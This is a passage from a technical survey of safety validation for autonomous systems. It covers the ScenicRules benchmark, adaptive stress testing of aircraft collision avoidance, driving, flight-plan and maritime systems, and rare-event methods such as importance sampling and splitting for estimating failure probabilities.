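*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that combines Scenic scenarios with a larger rulebook of 19 rules in seven groups. By default, rules that directly affect safety come first, and progress and comfort last. Users can reorder whole groups, for instance to let an ambulance put progress ahead of staying on the correct side of the road.

To check this order, Chang and colleagues compared it with people's choices between pairs of driving trajectories in 92 situations. The rulebook matched the majority's preference about 81% of the time, nearly as often as the typical individual did (about 84%). They differed, for example, when several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook ranked swerving to keep a distance higher, while most people preferred the car to hold its course.

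The benchmark has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. Chang and colleagues tested two driving agents in the MetaDrive simulator, running 30 simulations per scenario. One agent follows a given path using a conventional controller, and the other is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The error value is the sum of the weights of the broken rules, scaled so that breaking every rule gives 1.

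| Scenarios | Agent | Runs that broke at least one rule | Average error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Path follower | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, vehicles only | Neural network | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Path follower | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with pedestrians | Neural network | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Path follower | 99.3% | 0.470 |
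| Near-accident, vehicles only | Neural network | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Path follower | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Neural network | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The third column counts every run that breaks a rule, even a minor one, so its high shares don't necessarily mean serious failures. The error values are more useful because they give most weight to the important rules. By this measure, the neural network did slightly worse than the path follower in common scenarios and much better in near-accidents, perhaps because an agent that keeps to a given path cannot swerve.

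The same scenario could also produce different kinds of failure. In one scenario, a car goes straight through an intersection while an oncoming vehicle turns left. The car failed to yield and collided in one run, and in another it avoided the collision by swerving off the drivable area. Both agents are simple research systems, so these results don't indicate how well commercial driverless cars would do.

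## Adaptive stress testing: finding the most likely failure

The search methods described so far rank counterexamples by how badly they break a requirement, if they rank them at all. In traffic scenarios, they often return crashes that no controller could have avoided, such as when an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead searches for the failure that is most likely under a disturbance model. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer et al., 2015) introduced the method, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel et al., 2018) describes it more fully.

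### The search as a Markov decision process

Adaptive stress testing (AST) treats a simulated run as a series of decisions. At each time step, a search program called the solver chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading or a change in a pedestrian's speed. The simulator applies the disturbance, and the system under test reacts as usual.

The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a reward for each action, and a rule for the next state that depends only on the current state and action. In AST, the state is that of the whole simulation, including the system under test, and the actions are the disturbances. The solver tries to maximize the total reward over a run. With $x_t$ for the disturbance and $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, the reward is

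$$R = \begin{cases} \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at each step while the run continues} \\ R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability density from the disturbance model, $R_E$ is a nonnegative constant, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. For two aircraft, $d$ can be the shortest distance between them.

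A run that fails has the total reward

$$R_E + \sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) = R_E + \ln \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

The product is the density of the whole sequence of disturbances. Since $R_E$ is the same for every failure and the logarithm is increasing, the failure with the highest total reward also has the highest density. The penalty $d$ has to be large enough to outweigh differences in density. Otherwise an uneventful run, whose disturbances are all likely, could score higher than a failure.

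CRLFal, the competition tool that also uses reinforcement learning, has no probabilities in its reward, so it looks for any failure.

### One large error or four small ones

Suppose a controller receives one measurement at each of four steps. Each measurement has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the controller fails if the errors add up to 4 or more. The log-density of an error $x$ is $-x^2/2$ plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect how runs rank by likelihood, because every run has four errors.

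A single error of 4 with three perfect measurements scores $-16/2 = -8$. Four errors of 1 score $4 \times (-1/2) = -2$, the highest score of any failing sequence. The difference is 6, so the sequence of four small errors has $e^6$, or about 400, times the probability density of the sequence with one large error. The two failures also need different repairs, because a filter that discards implausible readings would stop the first but not the second.

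Some driving studies replace the log-density with a simpler score based on the Mahalanobis distance $M$. For a single variable, this is the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its expected value. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, use $-M$ at each step, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, use $-\ln(1+M)$. These scores can change which failure comes first:

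| Reward per step | One error of 4 | Four errors of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-density without the constant | −8 | −2 |
| $-M$ | −4 | −4 |
| $-\ln(1+M)$ | −1.6 | −2.8 |

The two failures receive the same total reward with $-M$, and the far less likely one receives a higher total reward with $-\ln(1+M)$. Failures found with these rewards involve few or small disturbances but are not necessarily the most likely.

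When runs differ in length, the normalizing constant in the log-density affects how failures rank. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the constant is −0.92 per step, so every additional step lowers the total. For a standard deviation of 0.1, it is +1.38, so every additional step with little disturbance raises the total. Switching from meters to decimeters turns 0.1 into 1, so the choice of units can determine whether an early or a late failure ranks first.

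### Monte Carlo tree search

The first solver for AST was Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts from the initial state, and each branch is a disturbance that the solver has tried at that point. Each iteration simulates one run:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the solver follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $Q$ is the average reward that followed this branch in earlier runs, $n$ is the number of times the solver has taken it, $N$ is the number of visits to the branching point, and $c$ sets how much the solver explores. This is an upper confidence bound, like the one in VerifAI's bandit sampler, so branches that the solver has rarely taken get a bonus.

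2. **Widening.** Disturbances are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible branches. If the solver tried a new one on every visit, it would never return to any of them and could not learn which are good. Progressive widening allows a new branch only while the number of branches is below $kN^{\alpha}$. Lee and colleagues used $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$ for the aircraft, which allows about 25 branches after 100 visits.

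3. **Rollout.** When the run reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, the solver adds it and completes the run with random disturbances.

4. **Update.** The solver adds up the rewards and adjusts the averages of all the branches it took.

The search often finds its best run during a rollout, which the tree does not record, so the solver stores that run separately. In theory, the search converges to the most likely failure as the number of iterations grows, but after a few thousand iterations the result is only the most likely failure found so far.

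#### Controlling only the random seed

Many simulators don't let an outside program read their state or set their disturbances. Lee and colleagues worked with a compiled program whose state was hidden, so they let the solver choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The seed determines which disturbance the simulator draws. The simulator only has to return the density of that disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. To get back to an earlier point, the solver restarts the simulator and replays the seeds up to that point.

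Seeds make AST easy to connect to existing software, but they limit the search. Seeds 41 and 42 can produce completely different disturbances, so the solver cannot refine a good disturbance by changing its seed slightly. One seed also sets all the disturbances in a step, so a seed that makes one pedestrian move in a useful way may make another do something unlikely and irrelevant.

### Deep reinforcement learning

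A neural network can replace the tree search in choosing disturbances. In Koren and colleagues' version, the network receives the positions and speeds of the pedestrians relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the solver draws the next disturbance. After each batch of simulations, the training algorithm, trust region policy optimization, compares the reward that followed each disturbance with the reward expected at that point. It then raises the probability of the disturbances that did better than expected, while limiting how far the network's choices may shift in one update.

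This method can refine a disturbance gradually, unlike a search over seeds, because similar network outputs have similar effects. If the simulator does not expose its state, a recurrent network can use its memory of earlier steps instead. The trained network can also generate disturbances for new starting conditions, whereas a search tree applies to only one starting condition.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance prototype

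ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical rate. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of it for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) was applied to the collision avoidance system ACAS X in 100 two-aircraft encounters drawn from a statistical model based on radar data, with a separate search of 2,000 iterations for each. The solver controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instructions from ACAS X. When it issued an instruction, the pilots obeyed after five seconds. AST found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. For the other 82, the result doesn't show whether the search missed a near collision or none was possible.

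The researchers also gave AST and plain Monte Carlo sampling the same computing time on 100 such encounters. AST found more near collisions as the time increased, while Monte Carlo sampling found none at any of the time limits they tried.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted. In one, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to a pilot who was above the other aircraft, but he was below it by the time he responded, so the climb took him toward it. ACAS X then reversed the advisory, but too late.

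With three aircraft, AST found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The most useful one occurred because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level while they climb or descend around it. In this encounter, all three received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. This failure had a density of $5.8 \cdot 10^{-7}$, compared with $1.0 \cdot 10^{-16}$ for another three-aircraft failure, in which one aircraft was caught between two others.

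The 18% figure is the share of searches that succeeded and does not measure how often aircraft nearly collide. In a separate evaluation with about six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000.

### Comparing two systems

A new system may be safer overall and still fail where the old one did not. Differential adaptive stress testing searches for such cases by running two simulators side by side, one with system A, the system under test, and one with the baseline, system B. The total reward of a pair of runs is the sum of:

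- $R_E$ if A fails, or $-d_A$ if it does not
- $-R_E$ if B fails, or $+d_B$ if it does not
- the log-densities of the disturbances in both runs

The solver thus gets the most reward when A fails and B stays far from failure. Both simulators receive the same seeds, so the disturbances are the same as long as the two systems behave alike. Once the systems give different instructions, the aircraft enter different states, and the same seed can produce different maneuvers. Some of the difference in outcome may then come from the pilots rather than the systems.

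Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters with each system under test and kept the ten best runs from each encounter, or 27,000 runs per system. When they tested ACAS X, 28 runs were near collisions that TCAS avoided. When they tested TCAS, 39 runs were near collisions that ACAS X avoided. These runs came from 10 encounters for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS, which are more informative counts because runs that start from the same encounter may be close variants.

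The failures point to a trade-off in the design of ACAS X. It alerts pilots later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 feet per second, and TCAS prevented the near collision that occurred with ACAS X by alerting both pilots earlier. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions at the wrong moment. In one run, the delay between its instructions and the pilots' reactions made the aircraft cross in altitude three times before they nearly collided.

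### The pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning on a simulated car that approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The solver controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. As a deliberate weakness, the car's driving program ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

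The table gives the number of simulated time steps and the total reward of the best collision. Rewards closer to zero mean smaller disturbances.

| Scenario | Tree search: steps | Deep learning: steps | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor errors | Deep learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 meters from the middle of the lane | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
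| One pedestrian, starting 4 meters away | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The step counts for tree search are averages for one search. Koren and colleagues multiplied them by 100, the number of searches they thought necessary for confidence in the results, and concluded that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps. Even after this multiplication, the conclusion is wrong for the second scenario, where deep learning needed 43% as many. Compared with a single tree search, deep learning needed about one-sixth as many steps in the first scenario and one-sixteenth as many in the third, but about 43 times as many in the second. A failure is easy to find in the second scenario because a pedestrian who just keeps walking gets hit.

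Deep learning found collisions with smaller disturbances than tree search did in all three scenarios. Tree search kept adding small sensor errors that had nothing to do with the collision, because it could only pick random seeds and almost no seed gives an error of exactly zero. Removing those errors from the score closes most of the gap in the first scenario but only about half of it in the third.

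Only the second scenario revealed a fault the designers could fix, because the car should have checked for people approaching the road. In the other two, the solver made a pedestrian turn and walk into the car.

### Flight plans

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested a commercial program, then in development, that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. The solver chose the waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and the wind at each one. A turn counted as a failure if its length in the program's output disagreed with the length implied by its angle and radius.

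Running the program on partial flight plans after every waypoint would have been too expensive, so the researchers ran it only on complete plans, at the end of each rollout. They also changed the reward to include severity. A failure scored well only if the mismatch was large enough to outweigh the improbability of the waypoints. Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
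| AST with tree search | 4,394 | run 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 |
| Random waypoints | 5 | run 128 |
| Random routes from a navigation database | 0 | – |

Many of the 4,394 failures had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row. Once the solver had found a failure, it also kept producing slight variations of it that earned a higher reward, so there were fewer separate faults than failures. AST found one kind of failure that the other methods missed, in which two waypoints were close together but not identical. In one example they were about 486 feet apart, and the computed turn overshot its end by about 3 nautical miles.

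The database contains predefined aircraft routes, and the developers normally search all combinations of its waypoints for failures. As a baseline, the researchers sampled 5,000 routes from it and found no failures (last row of the table). The failures may therefore be rare in practice, although a pilot could still enter two nearly identical waypoints by mistake.

### Ships in traffic

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) applied a form of AST to a ship with automatic collision avoidance. The solver steered two other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints during a run. The system under test slowed down and turned right when it detected a threat, but could respond to only one ship at a time.

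Because the simulator consisted of separate compiled models that hid much of their state, the researchers expected a recurrent network to do better than one without memory. They trained each type of solver five times on 100 traffic situations and counted how many ended in a collision with the ship under test.

| Solver | Average share of collisions | Range over five trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization with a recurrent network | 66.8% | 64–69% |
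| Proximal policy optimization without memory | 65.2% | 58–71% |
| Soft actor-critic | 51.8% | 43–57% |

Memory made the results more consistent, but the averages differed by only 1.6 percentage points, which is too little to show that memory helps find collisions. The test situations were the same 100 used in training, and the study has no baseline with random waypoints, so it is unclear how many of the collisions required learning.

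A second experiment shows that reusing a trained solver can make a modified system look safer than it is. When the researchers changed the system to turn left instead of right, the share of situations in which the solver caused a collision fell from 68% to 19%. This drop was weak evidence of improved safety, because the solver had learned to exploit right turns. After further training on both versions, it caused collisions in 55% of situations with either version.

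The study also departs from the original aim of AST, because its reward favors smooth courses and headings that intercept the ship under test but includes no probabilities estimated from real traffic. The other ships have no collision avoidance. The study therefore finds collisions in which the courses look plausible, but does not show that these collisions are the most likely ones.

### Unavoidable and repeated failures

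The crossing and flight-plan studies show that AST can return failures that are solely the pedestrian's fault, and that it can return the same failure many times. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) addresses each problem with a change to the reward.

For the first, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that assign responsibility for a crash. The rules compute the safe distance between two road users from their speeds, reaction times and braking ability. If they get too close, each must respond in a prescribed way, such as braking at or above a minimum rate. The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a chosen share of the run.

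The researchers trained a solver with each reward and drew 1,000 runs from each solver. With the original reward, the car behaved properly in most of the collisions. In one, it slowed down and a pedestrian walked into its side. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept it from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it. Whether the car counts as breaking the rules depends on the values set in them, such as the assumed reaction time, which was zero here.

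To get more varied failures, Corso and colleagues gave the solver a bonus for each failure based on how far its paths lay from those of earlier failures. They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians. The original reward had mostly produced one kind of failure, in which the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it. They report that their changes uncovered a larger and more varied set of failures. However, the solver no longer ranks failures by likelihood alone, so an unlikely failure can score higher than a likelier one if it is different enough from earlier failures.

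### Searching without a distance hint

Each application needs its own definition of miss distance. Defining it is easy for a car and a pedestrian but takes some thought for a flight plan with an inconsistent turn. If the requirement is written in STL, its robustness can serve as the miss distance, although this introduces plateaus and scale problems.

Koren and Kochenderfer point out that without a miss distance, the reward can lead the solver away from failures. A well-designed system fails only under unlikely disturbances, but the solver loses reward for each unlikely disturbance and gets no reward to offset this until a failure occurs. It may therefore learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure.

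Their solution adapts *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), an algorithm developed for video games with very rare rewards. Go-Explore keeps a list of points it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. For AST, Koren and Kochenderfer identify each point by the time step and a rounded value of the last disturbance, so they don't need the simulator's state. To return to a point, the solver replays the disturbances that led to it. It favors points it has rarely visited and points from which earlier runs earned high rewards.

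A second phase uses the backward algorithm to improve on the failure found in the first. The algorithm trains a neural network starting from the last step of the failing run, then from the second-to-last, and so on back to the beginning. At each stage, the network only has to learn one step before the part it has already learned.

The experiments used the crosswalk scenario with the distance hint switched off and the pedestrian starting farther away. The hardest version had 100 steps per run instead of 50. Go-Explore found collisions in scenarios where tree search and deep reinforcement learning found none, and the backward algorithm improved every failure it was applied to, including those from the other two solvers. These are still small problems, with one car and one pedestrian.

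### Dependence on the disturbance model

The "most likely" failure is the most likely one under the assumed probabilities. In Koren and colleagues' simulated crosswalk, the pedestrian holds his course on average, whatever the car does, and the researchers set the spread of his movements by hand. They acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behavior would depend on the car's position and on how attentive the pedestrian is.

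A modest error in the assumed spread of a disturbance can change which failure is most likely. Suppose one collision requires a sudden step of 4 standard deviations by the pedestrian, which scores −8, and another requires a sensor error of 3 standard deviations, which scores −4.5, so the sensor failure appears more likely. If pedestrians really vary twice as much as assumed, the same step is only 2 standard deviations and scores about −2.7, including the change in the constant. The pedestrian collision is then more likely, and designers who relied on the original scores would have fixed the sensor failure first.

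Even a model based on a lot of data can leave out something important. In the aircraft study, some near collisions occurred because a pilot suddenly climbed or dived toward another aircraft. Lee and colleagues note that such maneuvers are even rarer in reality than in their model, because the real system first warns pilots of nearby traffic and the simulator omitted these warnings. Experts can catch such errors by examining each failure, as the researchers did with the ACAS X developers.

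### The likeliest failure and the chance of failure

Even with a perfect disturbance model, the density of the most likely failure is not enough to determine the failure probability, because that also depends on how many other sequences fail. The controller that fails when four errors add up to 4 or more has a most likely failure that scores −2, and it fails in about 2.3% of runs. A second controller fails whenever any single error is larger than 2 in either direction. Its most likely failure, with one error of 2 and the rest zero, also scores −2, but it fails in about 17% of four-step runs. Over 100 steps, the score without the constant is still −2, while the failure probability is about 99%. Repairing only this controller's most likely failure, an error of 2 at one particular step, would hardly change that probability.

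## Estimating how often the system fails

Falsification searches for dangerous inputs, so a list of counterexamples doesn't give a failure probability. If a campaign finds 300 crashes in 1,500 simulations, the 20% crash rate depends on the search as well as the car, and a better optimizer would find more crashes with the same car. To estimate how often the car fails, engineers have to account for how likely each simulated run is under the disturbance model.

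### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws $N$ runs from the disturbance model and reports the share that fail. Each run counts as 1 with probability $P$ and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is $P(1-P)$. The average of $N$ independent runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$. Dividing this by $P$ gives the relative error:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{1}{P\,\varepsilon^2}$$

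For a failure probability of one in a million and a relative error of 10%, $N$ is $10^6 \times 100$, or 100 million runs. About 100 of them will fail. The accuracy depends on the number of failures, so a system that fails half as often needs twice as many runs for the same accuracy. At one second per simulation, 100 million runs take just over three years on one processor.

Some researchers have run enough simulations to get reliable reference values. For *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that crosses an intersection while its sensor mismeasures the position and speed of another vehicle. When the other vehicle came from the same road as the car, they needed 707.2 million runs to collect 1,028 collisions, or about 1.5 per million runs.

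### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution $q$, in which failures are common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure. If $w_i$ is the sequence of disturbances in run $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\,:\,w_i \text{ fails}} \frac{p(w_i)}{q(w_i)}, \qquad w_i \sim q$$

A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as under the disturbance model $p$ counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ gives some probability to every failure possible under $p$.

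Take the controller from the last section that receives four measurements with standard normal errors, and suppose that it fails only if the errors add up to 9.5 or more. The probability of this is 1.02 in a million, so plain sampling needs about 98 million runs for a 10% error. Now draw each error from a normal distribution with mean 2.375, a quarter of 9.5, instead of 0. About half of all runs then fail. For a run whose errors add up to $S$, the weight is

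$$\frac{p(w)}{q(w)} = e^{-2.375\,S + 11.28}$$

A run that barely fails, with $S = 9.5$, has a weight of about 0.0000126, and one with $S = 10.5$ about 0.0000012. With these weights, about 540 runs are enough for a 10% error.

The ideal $q$ would be the disturbance model restricted to failures. Every run would then have weight $P$, so a single run would give the exact answer. But computing that weight requires already knowing $P$, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal distribution.

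Long runs make this harder, because the weight is a product with one factor for each disturbance. If $q$ shifts the mean of each of 1,000 standard normal disturbances by only 0.2, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the weight multiplies the weight by more than 500, so a few runs dominate the estimate.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which S-TaLiRo and VerifAI use to search for failures, can also find a distribution for importance sampling. The user first chooses a type of distribution, such as a normal distribution with adjustable means. The method then repeats these steps:

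1. Draw a batch of runs from the current distribution, starting with the disturbance model.
2. Keep the runs closest to failure, for example the worst 1%.
3. Weight them by $p/q$ and fit a new distribution to them.

Once the worst runs are all failures, the method draws a final batch and applies the importance-sampling formula. For the controller with four errors, the worst 1% of the first batch have sums above about 4.65, and their errors average 1.33. If the second batch uses 1.33 as the mean of each error, almost 2% of its runs already fail.

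*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a simulated stretch of highway in California. Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove five other cars. The sampling distribution covered the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, and 404 weights of the network that drove them. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

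The table gives each method's estimate of the number of dangerous runs per 100,000 for a driving system that uses a camera, with standard errors. Each method had 50,000 runs.

| Threshold | 0.22 s | 0.23 s | 0.24 s | 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 45 ± 14 |
| Plain sampling | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 68 ± 11 |

O'Kelly and colleagues emphasize that the method had smaller standard errors at the rarer thresholds and report that it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. But its estimate is lower than plain sampling's at every threshold, and at 0.24 seconds the gap is about 2.5 times the combined standard error. The four columns come from the same runs, so the lower estimates could reflect a single chance deviation. They could also occur if the fitted distribution had neglected some kinds of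 dangerous traffic.

The method also needs simulations to fit its distribution. For a second driving system, which used laser measurements instead of a camera, the fitting took 500,000 simulations, and the estimate took another 100,000.

### Splitting and bridge sampling

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For the controller with four errors, about one run in ten has a sum above 2.6. About one in ten of those exceeds 4.7, and about the same fraction of the remaining runs exceeds each of the next limits, 6.2, 7.4, 8.5 and 9.5. Multiplying the six fractions gives a probability of about one in a million that the sum exceeds 9.5.

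To estimate each fraction, the method might start with 1,000 runs and keep the 100 closest to failure. It copies these until it has 1,000 again and changes each copy slightly at random. It accepts or rejects each change so that the copies are distributed as the disturbance model would distribute runs past the current limit. The method doesn't require choosing a suitable type of distribution, but the changes have to spread the copies across the whole region beyond each limit. If the copies stay close to their originals, the runs may all end up in one part of that region.

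Bridge sampling replaces the sharp limits with gradual ones. At stage $k$, it multiplies the density of each run by $e^{-\beta_k d}$, where $d$ is how far the run's safety margin is above the failure threshold. $\beta_k$ grows from stage to stage until nearly all the remaining runs are failures. The method then estimates how much total probability is lost between each pair of neighboring stages, using samples from both. This works well only if the two stages overlap.

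Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, increased the overlap by training neural networks that map each stage to a standard normal distribution. Their method also uses gradients of the safety margin. The table compares typical relative errors over ten trials, calculated from the published mean-square errors. For each problem, every method used the same number of simulations, between 50,000 and 100,000.

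| Problem | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Splitting | Bridge sampling | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
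| Racing program 1 | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing program 2 | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain sampling on the hill-climbing car, whose failures lie in a thin, sharply curved region that small random changes explore poorly. The racing results are less conclusive because they include only the scatter between trials, not any consistent bias. They still show why failure rates matter, since the two programs had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one failed about two and a half times as often as the other.

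### Estimates from a surrogate model

A surrogate model can further reduce the number of simulations. In Bayesian safety validation, which Robert Moss and colleagues introduced in 2023, the surrogate is a Gaussian process fitted to earlier runs. The method picks new runs where the surrogate is uncertain, where it predicts the boundary between passing and failing, and where it predicts likely failures. The method then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling on the surrogate, which requires no more simulations.

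The estimate then depends on how accurately the surrogate predicts the boundary. If a surrogate placed the limit for the four-error controller at 9.0 instead of 9.5, the estimate would be 3.4 in a million, more than three times the true value. It is safer to use the surrogate to choose where to sample and the simulator to determine which runs fail. A wrong boundary then mainly wastes simulations, as long as the sampling still reaches all the failures.

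Estimating a failure probability with a surrogate model usually takes one set of simulations to train the surrogate and another for the estimate. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same simulations to fit both the Gaussian process surrogate and the sampling distribution. The paper reports more accurate estimates than competing methods produce with the same number of simulations.

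### Dense reinforcement learning

Most moments in traffic are harmless, so the other cars' behavior needs to change only occasionally. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) let the surrounding cars drive as in recorded traffic except at critical moments, when one car may make a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network chooses. At all other moments $p$ and $q$ are the same, so only a few factors in the weight differ from 1.

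The network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favors a low-variance estimate. Ordinary training failed in a related task because almost none of the data involved danger. The researchers therefore removed the non-critical time steps, 99.78% of the total on a two-lane highway, and trained on the rest.

On 400 meters of that highway, the test car crashed an average of 0.16 times per million ordinary runs, and about once in 300 runs with the trained traffic. For a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, plain sampling needed 190 million runs, as the formula above predicts, and sampling with the trained traffic needed about 91,000. For 25-kilometer trips, the number of runs needed fell from 1.7 million to 1,800. These counts do not include training the network.

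In simulation, the researchers compared their weighted crash rates with the rates from 234 million ordinary runs, and the two agreed for each type of crash. When the network's own current choices generated its training data, the resulting traffic led to crash rates that were too low, so the researchers generated the data with a fixed policy instead.

They then drove a real car on two test tracks, with simulated traffic fed into its software. They reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, whereas plain sampling would need more than 20 million. No one could drive that many tests on a track, so these estimates were not checked directly, as the simulated ones were.

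### Reusing results from a related system

Engineers often have results from an earlier version of the system or from a cheaper simulator. The method of control variates uses such results to improve an estimate. Suppose the new system fails in 8 of 100 scenarios and the old one in 10 of the same 100, but the old one fails in only 7% of a much larger sample. The 100 scenarios were probably harder than average, so the method lowers the estimate for the new system:

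$$\hat P = 0.08 + \beta\,(0.07 - 0.10)$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, this gives 5.6%. The best $\beta$ depends on how closely the two systems' results are correlated. If their correlation is 0.9 and the old system's failure rate is known precisely, the variance falls to 19% of its original value, so the new system needs about a fifth as many runs. But if the new system fails once in a million runs, 100 shared scenarios will almost certainly contain no failure to compare.

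For this reason, *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses control variates to choose tests rather than to estimate a failure rate. The method combines a few tests of the target system with many tests of a system that is easier to test, and predicts how dangerous each scenario is for the target. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods in tasks that included driving and a four-legged robot.

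In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a failure predictor on a substitute for the system under test and correct it as results from the real system come in. They draw most scenarios from the region that the predictor marks as dangerous. They draw a fixed share from ordinary traffic, so that an error in the predictor cannot rule out any failure completely.

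### Missing a whole kind of failure

An importance-sampling estimate can be far too low and still have a small error bar. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a system with one standard normal disturbance that fails if the disturbance is very large in either direction. If the system fails above 4 and below −4, each kind of failure has a probability of about 32 in a million, and the total is about 63 in a million.

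If a search has found only the failures above 4, the engineer might sample from a normal distribution centered there. After 10,000 runs, the estimate would be about 32 in a million, half the true value, with a standard error of about 2%. A run below −4 is now more than eight standard deviations from the center and will practically never occur, but if it did, its weight would be at least 26 billion. The estimate is correct on average only because these rare runs have such large weights.

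The missed failures can also be more common than the ones found. If the system failed below −3 instead of −4, the true probability would be 44 times the estimate, and the estimate would still have a 2% error bar.

Arief and colleagues observed this in an experiment with two disturbances and two separate failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region, and its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its reported error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. A mixture of two normal distributions performed well, but in practice an engineer wouldn't know to use two. Using many components doesn't solve this, since *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that adding more can worsen the results of an existing mixture method.

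### What the diagnostics miss

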